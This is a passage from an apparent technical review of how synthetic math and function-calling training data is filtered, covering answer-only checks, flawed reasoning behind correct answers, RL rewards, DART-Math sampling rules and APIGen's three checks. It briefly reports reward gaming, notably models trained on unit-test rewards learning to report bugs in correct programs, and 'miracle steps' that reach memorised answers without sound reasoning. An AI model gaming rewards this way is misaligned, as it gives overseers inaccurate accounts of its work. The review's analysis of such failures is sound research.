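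Masking also improved the trained models. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 128,000 examples from each kind of prompt and tested it on 1,000 problems from each benchmark. With masked solutions, the score on GSM8K rose from 73.8% to 77.7%. On MATH it rose from 36.9% to 37.4%, a difference too small to mean much in a single run. Mixtral probably benefited from the outline of the method. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four newer models the correct answers to problems and found no consistent improvement in their reasoning.

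### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Masking prevents copying from the prompt, but a model can still reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Toshniwal and colleagues give an example from their dataset. The areas of two squares are in the ratio 25:36, and the question asks for the ratio of their perimeters. Taking square roots gives the correct answer, 5:6. Mixtral instead treated the question as multiple choice. It made up five options (5/6, 5/4, 5/3, 5/2 and 5/1) and chose the one closest to 25/36, which was 5/6. If the areas were in the ratio 4:9, the same program would still choose 5/6, but the right answer would be 2:3. The program is spurious, like the SQL query that counted orders instead of customers.

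The team described such solutions as rare based on reading examples, but did not count them. They left the problem to future work and suggested having a model such as GPT-4 grade the solutions.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had people check each step of solutions from six open models that reached the correct answer. The readers looked for missing steps, faulty logic, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, and ignored small slips that didn't affect the answer. They found flawed solutions from every model and on every benchmark, and more of them on harder problems. In one flawed solution, Llama 3.1 70B wrote seven headings about what it would calculate, then gave the correct answer, 245, without calculating anything.

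Drawing more attempts did not solve this. Wang and colleagues found that flawed solutions distort pass@N, the share of problems with at least one right answer in N attempts, more than they distort other scores. Toshniwal and colleagues' coverage figures are pass@N scores, with N as high as 896, so some of the problems covered only after hundreds of attempts probably have only flawed solutions.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the flaws into types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from a small Qwen model trained with rewards based only on the final answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, and four annotators checked and revised them. The table gives their examples and counts.

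| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralising | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused work, then suddenly the correct answer | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
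| Errors that don't affect the outcome | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Miracle steps seem to happen partly because the model has memorized the answer. The researchers had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where it had made a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems where it had made other errors. A model that has memorized an answer can put it at the end of any reasoning. But this is only a correlation, and the same pattern could appear if the problems with miracle steps were easier.

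*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems and stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and graduate students with experience in mathematics competitions judged the reasoning. The table shows how many of the correct answers in each study human readers judged to have flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues' figures combine two versions of their model, the second trained with a different reward.

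| Problems | Study | Correct answers | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mang and colleagues | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024, a US contest | Mang and colleagues | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a later NVIDIA dataset | Guo and colleagues | 52 | 22 | 42% |
| AMC 2023, a US contest | Mang and colleagues | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | Guo and colleagues | 52 | 24 | 46% |
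| OlympiadBench | Mang and colleagues | 236 | 124 | 53% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Guo and colleagues | 13 | 13 | 100% |

(Guo and colleagues' introduction gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but their results show that 57.7% is the share with sound reasoning.)

These rates depend on how strict the readers were. Mang and colleagues count dividing by x without comment as a flaw, but many teachers would let it pass. The studies also used different models from Mixtral, and most of their problems were harder than those in OpenMathInstruct-1. The closest comparison is the 14% for MATH. At that rate, about 110,000 of the dataset's 787,000 MATH solutions would be flawed, which is hard to call rare. Flawed solutions may well be rare for GSM8K, where the problems are easier and nearly all the solutions use code.

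### What later datasets do

In 2024, the best model trained on OpenMathInstruct-1 scored 84.6% on GSM8K and 50.7% on MATH, about as well as models trained on GPT-4's solutions. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the filter has stayed in use. Wang and colleagues list DART-Math and AceMath, both from 2024, among the projects that select training solutions by the final answer alone.

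NVIDIA's follow-up, OpenMathInstruct-2, has 14 million pairs and includes 592,000 new model-written questions with no answer key. For this project, Toshniwal and colleagues also tested how much bad data a model can tolerate by mixing in solutions with wrong answers or pairing correct solutions with the wrong questions. The trained model's MATH score held up until more than about 20% of the data was bad. If this also applies to flawed reasoning, a 14% share would do little harm. But the test counted only final answers, so it could not detect whether a model had learned to reason badly and still get the right result.

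A second filter could check the reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at this. Mang and colleagues had better results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they gave the correct answer and a description of each type of flaw. It approved 462 of the 555 solutions that human annotators had labeled sound and only 9 of the 304 they had labeled flawed. As a filter, it would raise the share of sound solutions from 65% to 98% but discard 17% of the sound ones. Its agreement with the human labels may be somewhat inflated, since Gemini drafted the flaw categories and the annotators could consult language models.

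### The same check as a reward

Developers also use the answer check in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program rewards the attempts with the right answer, and training makes those attempts more likely. Unlike a filter, which acts once on the output of a fixed teacher, the reward acts repeatedly on the model in training, so a trick that produces right answers could become more and more common.

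Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the opposite should happen. The quantities are the same as in the precision formula in the first section. The model reasons soundly with probability q. Sound attempts get the right answer at rate α and unsound ones at rate β. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO, a common training method, compares each reward with the average for the group of attempts at the same problem:

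μ = qα + (1 − q)β

advantage = (reward − μ) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. On average, the advantages are:

sound attempts: (1 − q)(α − β) / σ

unsound attempts: −q(α − β) / σ

As long as sound reasoning is more likely to give the right answer (α > β), sound attempts have a positive average advantage and unsound ones a negative one. For example, if 30% of attempts are sound (q = 0.3), and sound and unsound attempts reach the right answer with probabilities α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41. Divided by the reward's standard deviation, the average advantage is about 1.0 for sound attempts and −0.43 for unsound ones.

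But these are averages over all unsound attempts. An unsound attempt that reaches the right answer has an advantage of 1.2, the same as a sound one. A trick that works 80% of the time, such as recalling a memorised answer, would have an average advantage of about 0.8 and would spread. By this argument, unsound reasoning as a whole should decline, but some kinds could still grow.

Evidence from mathematics does not show that false accepts make up a growing share of right answers. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with answer-only rewards. With enough attempts, the untrained model found right answers to as many problems as the trained one. But when they counted only solutions that another model judged sound, the trained model was ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The improvement began early in training.

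Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, got a less encouraging result. They had a model judge the right answers of three models before training and found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with answer-only rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30%, so the number of flawed right answers must have grown along with the number of sound ones. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain why they disagree.

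Some evidence of harm comes from other kinds of tasks. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to debug code, with unit tests as the only reward, learned to report bugs in correct programs. It also cites a finding that systematic false accepts can make training collapse in ways the overall error rate does not predict.

Ding and colleagues address this by giving a solution a reward of 1 if it is sound, 0 if it is flawed but reaches the right answer, and −1 if its answer is wrong. A small model trained to find the first error in a solution decides which ones are flawed. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so a 0 reinforces an attempt while most attempts are wrong and discourages it once most are right. Early in training, the model can therefore still learn from flawed solutions that reach the right answer. This method reduced the share of flawed solutions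 and improved scores on contest problems.

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a model that scores the reasoning from 0 to 10 against a list of criteria for each problem. On the 2024 AIME problems, they counted how often at least one of 1,024 attempts was both right and graded by Gemini as soundly reasoned. This rose from 26.7% with answer-only rewards to 62.6% with the new ones. Gemini also detected 71% fewer miracle steps. The change was smaller in the human labels, where the flawed share of right answers fell from 38% to 33%.

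## MetaMathQA and DART-Math: how hard problems drop out

Even a filter that makes no mistakes changes the mix of the data. Suppose a teacher model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and a builder draws M attempts and keeps every correct one. On average the dataset gains Mp examples of that problem. The probability that it gains none is

(1 − p)^M

With 20 attempts per problem, a problem the model solves with probability p = 0.5 contributes 10 examples on average. A problem with p = 0.02 contributes 0.4 on average, and 67% of the time it contributes none. The easier problem gets 25 times as many examples on average, even though the filter judges every answer correctly.

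More attempts solve only part of this. With 100 attempts per problem, the chance that the hard problem is missing falls from 67% to 13%. But the average number of correct solutions rises to 50 for the easy problem and 2 for the hard one, which is still 25 to 1. A dataset can therefore cover nearly every problem and still consist mostly of solutions to easy ones, as OpenMathInstruct-1 does. The formula may also explain why that dataset's coverage grew so slowly. Finding one correct answer takes about 1/p attempts, so problems with p near 0.001 need ten times as many attempts as problems with p near 0.01.

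### The missing half of Level 5

MetaMathQA is a set of 395,000 mathematics examples written with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For one part, the model answered each original MATH training problem several times, and the builders kept the responses with the right final answer. People had already graded the MATH problems by difficulty, from Level 1 to Level 5, so a separate group, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), could check in *DART-Math* which problems survived at each level.

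DART-Math found no new response for 51.1% of the Level 5 problems. Level 5 makes up about 31% of MATH's training problems but supplied only 10.5% of the responses. The average Level 5 problem therefore got about a quarter as many responses as the average problem from the other levels.

The table shows the coverage at each level. The second row is for ordinary rejection sampling, which makes the same number of attempts at every problem, and the third is for the team's method. Both rows use DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small open-weight model trained for mathematics.

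| Coverage of MATH training problems | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 98.1% | 93.6% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary rejection sampling | 99.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 62.9% |
| DART-Math | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

(The paper also gives MetaMathQA's overall coverage as 82.8%. The figures by level imply about 75%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

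The imbalance can grow when a model trains on its own filtered answers and then generates the next round of data. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found that it worsened each round until solutions to difficult problems had almost disappeared. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, counted how often each example in a science dataset was used for training over ten rounds. Hard examples were used once or twice, while easy ones were used 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72% of the examples in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later.

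### Uniform and Prop2Diff

Tong's team reasoned that hard problems were missing because they had been tried too few times, and that a modest model could solve most of them with enough attempts. When they drew more than 100 responses per problem from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, it solved 90% of a set of 500 MATH test problems at least once. They then tried two rules for deciding how long to keep sampling.

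The Uniform rule aims for the same number of correct responses to every problem:

1. Draw a response and compare its final answer with the reference answer.
2. Keep the response if the answers match.
3. Repeat until the problem has 40 correct responses, or until the number of attempts reaches a cap.

The Prop2Diff rule (short for "proportional to difficulty") gives harder problems more:

1. Estimate the problem's fail rate, which is the number of wrong responses divided by the number of all responses.
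2. Set a target in proportion to the fail rate, up to 192 correct responses for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest.
3. Sample until the problem reaches its target or the cap.

Under Prop2Diff, the target is 96 for a problem the model fails half the time and about 10 for one it fails 5% of the time.

Neither rule involves running generated code. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL wrote its solutions in prose, and a script extracted the final answers and used SymPy, an algebra library, to check whether two expressions were equal. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for an execution filter, because it depends only on the pass rate and the number of attempts. Tong and colleagues expect the same bias toward easy problems in generated code.

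DART-Math applied both rules to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, producing two datasets of about 590,000 examples each. The table gives the average number of responses per problem and the Level 5 share calculated from those averages.

| | GSM8K | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 share of MATH responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 39.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 37.1 | 29% |
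| Prop2Diff | 8.5 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 54.9 | 79.6 | 107.1 | 47% |

Uniform nearly restores the original mix, in which 31% of the problems are at Level 5. Prop2Diff deliberately includes a larger share of hard problems, because the team believed that models learn more from them.

### What the extra attempts bought

To test the rules, the team also built a dataset of the same size by ordinary rejection sampling with the same teacher. They then trained four models on each of the three datasets. Because the amount of data and its source are the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the mix. The average in the table covers six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH and four that test other kinds of mathematics, from school exercises to olympiad problems.

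| Model trained | Measure | Ordinary | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| | GSM8K | 82.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| | Average of six | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 |
| | GSM8K | 81.7 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| | Average of six | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | MATH | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| | GSM8K | 88.2 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
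| | Average of six | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| | GSM8K | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.6 |
| | Average of six | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two small general models gained 5 to 7 points on MATH. The two models that were already good at mathematics gained about one point on average. The paper gives no error bars, so a gain that small could be noise. The team thinks the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these 15,000 problems. In a separate test, increasing the MATH data from a few thousand examples to nearly a million raised DeepSeekMath-7B's score by only 3 points, compared with more than 20 for the weaker models. A strong model would probably improve more from new problems than from additional solutions to the same ones.

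All four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on the easy GSM8K problems with Prop2Diff than with ordinary sampling. The minimum of one response per problem is meant to limit this loss, and removing it in small datasets lowered GSM8K scores by about 8 points. But when the team added one response for each hard problem that ordinary sampling had missed, MATH scores barely improved. Apparently one example is enough for a problem the student can nearly solve, but hard problems take several. Coverage is therefore a weak measure of how well a dataset represents hard problems.

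The added computation comes from sampling. A dataset of 590,000 examples takes about 1.2 million attempts if half the attempts succeed. For Uniform, more than 90% of the problems reached their target with a cap of 2,048 attempts per problem and about 5 million attempts in total. For Prop2Diff, getting the same share of problems to their target required a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts in total. This fits the formula, since a problem with p = 0.02 needs about 2,000 attempts to yield 40 correct responses and about 9,400 to yield its Prop2Diff target of 188.

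The DART-Math team went further and got more than 95% of the problems to their targets, which took about 150 million attempts, or 160 days of computing on a single NVIDIA A100 chip. At the speed they report, 15 million attempts would have taken about 18 days, so most of the computing time went to the last few percent of the problems. They suspect that stopping at 85% or 90% would have worked nearly as well, but did not test it. The attempts have to be generated only once per dataset, and the teacher was smaller and cheaper to run than the GPT-4 models that many earlier projects had used. Even so, generating the data took far more computing than training on it, since one pass over the finished data with an 8-billion-parameter model takes only about one chip-day.

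### Cheaper ways to restore the balance

A builder with too many easy examples can also discard some. OpenMathInstruct-1 had hundreds of solutions for some MATH problems and very few for others, and Toshniwal and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 64,000 solutions from it. Naive downsampling picks solutions at random from the whole dataset, so it preserves the imbalance. Fair downsampling takes one random solution from each problem in turn and repeats until it has enough. With 6,978 problems, that meant about nine solutions per problem, or all of them for problems that had fewer.

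They trained Mistral-7B on each selection, together with 64,000 GSM8K solutions chosen the same way. Fair downsampling raised accuracy from 35.0% to 37.0% on 1,000 MATH validation problems, and from 74.3% to 75.3% on 1,000 from GSM8K. The MATH gain is only 20 problems in a single run, which is weak evidence, but it agrees with the DART-Math results, and the method requires no extra sampling. It cannot help with problems that have no solutions in the pile. Hard problems also remained hard for the student. A model trained on a larger fair selection of 512,000 solutions answered 72.4% of the Level 1 validation problems and 16.3% of those at Level 5.

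*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a cheaper sampling rule than DART-Math's. The model makes 2 attempts at every problem, then 10 more at each problem with no correct answer so far, then 100 more at each one that still has none. The pipeline keeps every correct response from all three rounds. The effect on the two problems from the start of this section is large:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
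| Average attempts | 4.5 | 90 |
| Average correct responses kept | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Chance of keeping none | under 0.1% | 10% |

The ratio of examples falls from 25:1 to about 1.3:1, and the hard problem uses 95% of the attempts. But each problem ends up with only a few examples, and the DART-Math experiments suggest that hard problems need more.

Builders can also raise p. Ding, Xi and colleagues give the model guiding questions on problems it fails, so that fewer attempts fail. The masked solutions in OpenMathInstruct-1 had a similar effect.

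Meta's Llama 3 team also had to restore the balance of its coding data, because the strict model judge described in the first section removed too many hard prompts. Stricter tests tend to do the same. The judge scored responses that had already been selected for quality: for each prompt, the team had drawn 10 to 30 responses and picked the best with a reward model, which estimates how good a response is. The team kept the strict standard and revised some of the hardest responses until they met it.

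*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that these revisions gave the best benchmark results, but it gives no figures for the earlier drop or the recovery. In another data-cleaning step, the team sorted groups of similar examples by quality multiplied by difficulty, so a harder example usually ranked above an easier one of the same quality.

### Lucky answers to hard problems

This extra sampling also collects more solutions that are right by luck. As in the thousand-problem example, extra attempts don't make any one kept solution more likely to be flawed, but they give more weight to hard problems, where flawed solutions are most common.

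Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open models for *ProcessBench* and had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the first wrong step in each. They kept only the solutions on which three experts agreed, discarding about 30%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a wrong step rose with problem difficulty, from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems.

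Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the kept solutions are flawed at Levels 1 to 4 of MATH and 35% at Level 5. The flawed share of MATH responses would then be about 13% with MetaMathQA's mix, 17% with Uniform's and 22% with Prop2Diff's. A rise of this size would matter, because in the OpenMathInstruct-2 experiments the student's score began to drop once more than about 20% of the data was bad.

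Prop2Diff is especially vulnerable to lucky guesses and wrong reference answers, because it seeks more responses for problems with higher fail rates. If the teacher never solves a problem soundly but guesses the answer once in 50 attempts, the fail rate is 98% and the target is 188 responses. After about 9,400 attempts, the filter has kept 188 correct guesses. A wrong reference answer is worse, because correct solutions count as failures, the fail rate is close to 100%, and every response the filter keeps is wrong. The cap on attempts limits the number of these bad responses as well as the computation.

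Mang and colleagues picked out 32 problems of this kind, which their small Qwen model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts but always through flawed reasoning. Any filter based on final answers would have counted all 32 problems as covered. They also tracked the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved as the number of attempts grew. The share kept rising when only the answer had to be right, but levelled off at around 64 attempts when the reasoning also had to be sound. DART-Math's caps were in the thousands, though MATH problems are easier than AIME problems and its teacher was a different model.

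A stronger teacher would reduce flawed reasoning but not eliminate it. On the same 32 problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 12 of 25 for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini.

AdaSTaR tests the objection most directly. Koh and colleagues trained small models on their own correct answers. In one version, they prioritised the examples the model had tried least recently and, among those, the ones it most often got wrong. They had GPT-4o check 100 kept solutions from each method on four datasets. Favouring harder examples raised the rate of flawed reasoning by 9% on average. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 75.9% to 68.3%. When they also mixed in easier examples while the model was still weak, accuracy rose to 77.8%.

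Nearly all of the fall came from one benchmark of questions about cause and effect, where accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 52.4%. Average accuracy on the other five fell by only 0.7 points. The method also probably adds more flawed solutions than DART-Math's, because on the datasets outside mathematics a model that failed an example was given the correct answer before trying again, and could simply copy it. The experiment shows that favouring hard examples can lower the quality of the reasoning, but the risk is probably smaller for a fixed teacher that is never given the answers.

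DART-Math provides only indirect evidence about whether lucky solutions harm the student models. The students did better on average when trained on more hard problems, including on benchmarks unrelated to the training problems, so any harm was smaller than the benefit. But those benchmarks also check only the final answer, so they would miss a student that had learned to reach correct answers without sound reasoning. The paper notes that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, but does not examine the problem further.

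Revising responses until they pass, as the Llama 3 team did with its coding data, carries a similar risk, because each revision makes it more likely that a wrong response will pass an imperfect judge. For mathematics, the team also checked the reasoning by training reward models to score individual steps and removing solutions with bad ones. On the more challenging problems, it used these scores in a tree search, which tries several possible next steps and continues from the most promising. The extra computing then goes to finding sound steps rather than generating additional complete solutions. But the search depends on the quality of the step scores, and Zheng and colleagues found that the openly available models for scoring steps mostly did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

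## APIGen: running the API call before keeping it

Unlike mathematics benchmarks, most requests to software tools do not come with answer keys. The right answer to "What is the weather in Palo Alto?" changes through the day. Someone training a model on such requests can still run the tool, but has no reference answer to compare the result with.

Function calling lets language models use tools. A developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and parameters, the input values it takes. The model reads the user's request and writes a call, such as `get_current_weather(location="Palo Alto", units="Celsius")`. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model. Training examples for function calling use the call as the label.

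*xLAM* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) reports several kinds of error in public function-calling data: calls to functions that were not on the list provided, arguments the function does not have, lists written as plain text, and values that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A script can find the first three by comparing the call with the function's description, and can repair most of the type errors by converting the value. Invented values are harder to find because a correct value often differs from the user's words, as when "tomorrow" becomes a date. The team used language models to judge those.

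### Three checks on a weather query

*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline at the software company Salesforce that also runs each call. The teacher model gets instructions, descriptions of one or more functions and a few sample requests with their calls, and it writes several new requests with the calls that answer them. Some requests need one call and others need several at once, such as a request for the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris. In some cases the teacher has to choose among several functions.

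Each pair then goes through three checks:

1. The format check parses the output and drops the pair if a call uses a function or argument that is not in the description.
2. The execution check runs the call. Python functions run in a separate process, and web services receive a real request. The pair fails if the call returns an error or takes too long.
3. The semantic check gives the request, the available functions, the call and its result to a second language model, which decides whether they fit together.

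The table shows how the checks would treat some possible labels for the Palo Alto question.

| Call written by the teacher | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `get_forecast(location="Palo Alto")`, a function not on the list | Fails the format check |
| `get_current_weather(town="Palo Alto")` | Fails the format check, because there is no argument called `town` |
| `get_current_weather(location="Palo Altoo")` | Fails the execution check if the service returns an error |
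| `get_current_weather(location="Paris")` | Runs, and should fail the semantic check |
| `get_current_weather(location="Palo Alto", units="Celsius")` | Passes all three |

Execution establishes little about the Paris call, because the service returns a real temperature for the wrong city. Catching the error requires a model that reads the request.

Liu and colleagues give the last call as the label for this question in their documentation. The user never mentioned Celsius, and someone in California may well expect Fahrenheit. The service accepts both units, so running the call cannot show which one the user wanted.

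The judge sees both the call and its result, so it can reject a pair when the service reports success but returns an error message or irrelevant data. But the judge is also told that functions may be placeholders, that long results may be cut off, and that the main criterion is whether the calls match the request. So for most pairs, it is probably comparing a request with calls that the teacher also wrote.

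Pairs that pass all three checks also join the pool of samples included in the teacher's later prompts. This adds variety, but a wrongly accepted pair can then become a pattern for new examples.

### What the checks removed

The team ran the pipeline with four open-weight teachers, two from DeepSeek and two from Mistral, and aimed for 40,000 pairs from each. The last column is the number of pairs that failed the semantic check divided by the number that ran successfully.

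| Teacher | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic | Kept | Yield | Share of successful calls that the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 34.42% | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 38.46% | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 65.96% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 84.15% | 6% |

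(The counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to 39,000. Another 1,000 format failures would complete the total, so 3,311 is probably a slip for 4,311.)

With the two weaker teachers, the judge decided that about a third of the calls that ran did not do what the request asked. An execution check alone would have kept all of them. The proportion also depends on the task, since CRAFT's judges rejected 60% of the programs that ran and produced a full result.

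Execution still removed more pairs than either of the other checks for three of the four teachers. Liu and colleagues list missing arguments and wrong types among the causes, and a stricter comparison of the call with the function's description would catch both without a live service. Running the call is most useful when the description is incomplete or wrong, for example when a service accepts only certain city codes but its description omits this restriction.

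Salesforce released the pairs from the two strongest teachers, about 60,000 in total. Three people inspected 600 of them and found problems in 28, or 4.7%, such as inaccurate parameter values or unnecessary calls. The paper describes these as minor, but a wrong parameter value makes the label wrong. At that rate, the dataset would contain about 2,800 flawed pairs.

This gives a rough upper limit on the share of flawed pairs the judge caught. For these two teachers, it rejected 9,028 pairs that had run successfully. It therefore caught at most 9,028 of about 11,800 flawed pairs, or roughly three quarters, and fewer if some of the rejected pairs were correct. That is a respectable ceiling, since the Llama 3 judge in FALCON removed only 29% of the bad text-to-SQL pairs. But nobody inspected a sample of the rejected pairs, so the false reject rate is unknown. The preprint's abstract describes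 the three checks as "ensuring" the data's reliability. The conference version of *APIGen* uses "improving" instead, which fits these numbers better.

Liu and colleagues tested the rejected pairs indirectly, by measuring their effect on training. They trained two small models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the filtered data. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that then had 2,000 cases, the 1B model scored 74.41% and the 7B model 85.65%. Adding the pairs that had failed the semantic or execution check back into the training data lowered both scores, and the smaller model's score fell more.

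More training data usually helps, so the drop is good evidence that many of the rejected pairs were harmful, though not that nearly all of them were. Mixing all the rejected pairs back in could lower the scores even if a quarter of them were correct. The experiment also gives little evidence about how strict the judge should be. Testing that would require training on data filtered with looser and tighter versions of the same check.

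### Tools that never reached the teacher

The APIGen team removed most of the available tools before the teacher model wrote anything. They started from ToolBench, a collection of 16,464 web services from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish them. They dropped services with badly parsed documentation and those that took no parameters, which they considered too easy. They then sent test requests and dropped any service that returned an error, timed out or no longer existed. They rewrote unclear descriptions of working services.

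This left 3,539 services, or 21% of the original collection. Adding 134 Python functions brought the total to 3,673 tools. The paper does not break down the 12,925 removed services by cause, so an unknown number of them were working.

Leaving out functions without parameters removes requests like "What are today's headlines?" when the service needs no further information. Such calls are trivial to write, but a model still has to recognise when the function is the right one and when to leave the parentheses empty instead of making up an argument.

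The access test would tend to remove tools that need a login, though Liu and colleagues do not discuss such tools. A calendar, a bank account or a company's customer records will refuse a request without a valid account, so the script gets much the same result as it would from a broken service. Argilla, which makes open-source tools for building datasets, ran into a simpler version of this problem in its guide to reproducing APIGen. The guide used only Python functions, for simplicity, because the filter needs access to the code to run it.

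Tools that change something are harder to check by running them. A builder cannot book 40,000 flights to see which labels work. Even with a test account, a call's result depends on what happened earlier. A call that cancels order 1042 succeeds once and then fails because the order is already cancelled, so a correct example can fail because another one ran first. Calls that only look something up are much safer to run, so a pipeline that relies on live services will probably contain mostly those.

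Services whose results change, such as weather services, can pass the access test, but a stored result soon goes out of date, so the builder cannot reuse it as a reference answer. The service can also become unavailable. Wang, Heinecke and colleagues reported in Salesforce's announcement of the xLAM models that an interruption at ToolBench had delayed the test results for their largest model. An outage during filtering would cause valid calls to be rejected.

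Running calls also cannot produce examples in which the right response is to make no call. The APIGen team made 8,000 of these from pairs that had already passed. They removed a needed function or one of its required parameters, then changed the label to an empty call or a short explanation. For example, a request for the weather in Palo Alto might come with only a function for house prices. The new label is correct as long as no other function on the list can do the job.

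### Why every stock is Apple

A dataset can cover thousands of functions and still use each of them in only a few ways. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, give the example of a function that looks up share prices. Unless the builder prevents it, the data will mostly contain popular companies such as Apple (ticker symbol AAPL). A student model may then correctly turn "Apple" into AAPL but fail on companies it has rarely seen.

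Researchers compared APIGen's data with their own by drawing 20 values of the same type, such as 20 city names, and measuring how evenly these spread over groups of similar values. If all 20 fall into different groups, the score is log₂ 20, or 4.32. Their data scored 4.32 and APIGen's scored 3.84, which is equivalent to an even spread over about 14 groups. Repeatedly asking a model for values, with no attempt at variety, scored 2.35, equivalent to about five groups. Their method optimises this score directly, so a perfect result is not surprising. On a measure that it did not optimise, the gap was smaller, 0.55 compared with 0.49.

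APIGen's prompt may be partly responsible, since it instructs the teacher to use plausible values and, where a function needs a date, "a typical and reasonable date". Execution could add to the problem, because an obscure ticker is more likely than AAPL to return an error. But execution is probably not the main cause, because ToolACE, another synthetic dataset, uses invented functions and also scored well below the new data.

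To get more variety, Greenstein and colleagues first group parameters with similar meanings, so that the cities in a weather function and a hotel function count together. They choose a function and ask a model for argument values unlike those already used. The model then writes a request to match the call. Over several rounds, the pipeline keeps the candidates that add the most variety and pass a model's check for realism. They found that writing the call first made the request and the call agree better. COAL-SQL also writes its queries before its questions.

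They checked 100 random examples from each dataset by hand and found similar rates of correctness. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal-sized sets of roughly 1,800 examples and tested it on BFCL.

| Type of BFCL request | No extra training | APIGen | ToolACE | Greenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function offered, one call needed | 50.0% | 61.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Several functions offered, one call needed | 53.0% | 82.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
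| One function offered, several calls needed | 48.5% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Several functions offered, several calls needed | 34.5% | 83.5% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| No suitable function offered | 1.3% | 97.5% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| All | 38.3% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 85.2% |

The eight-point lead over APIGen's data is large, but the datasets differ in more than variety. Greenstein and colleagues also gave each request harder wrong options by choosing functions related to the correct one, and had a judge remove any that could also answer the request. That may explain part of the lead when the model has to choose among several functions, but it cannot explain the 20-point lead when only one function is offered. The comparison also covers only small samples, and APIGen's full 60,000 pairs presumably include many more unusual values than a sample of 1,800.

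### Checking without running

*GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) generated its data without executing any functions. The team at Alibaba had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 4,500 conversations, about half of them with several turns, around 1,000 function descriptions from BFCL. Gemini also made up the functions' results.

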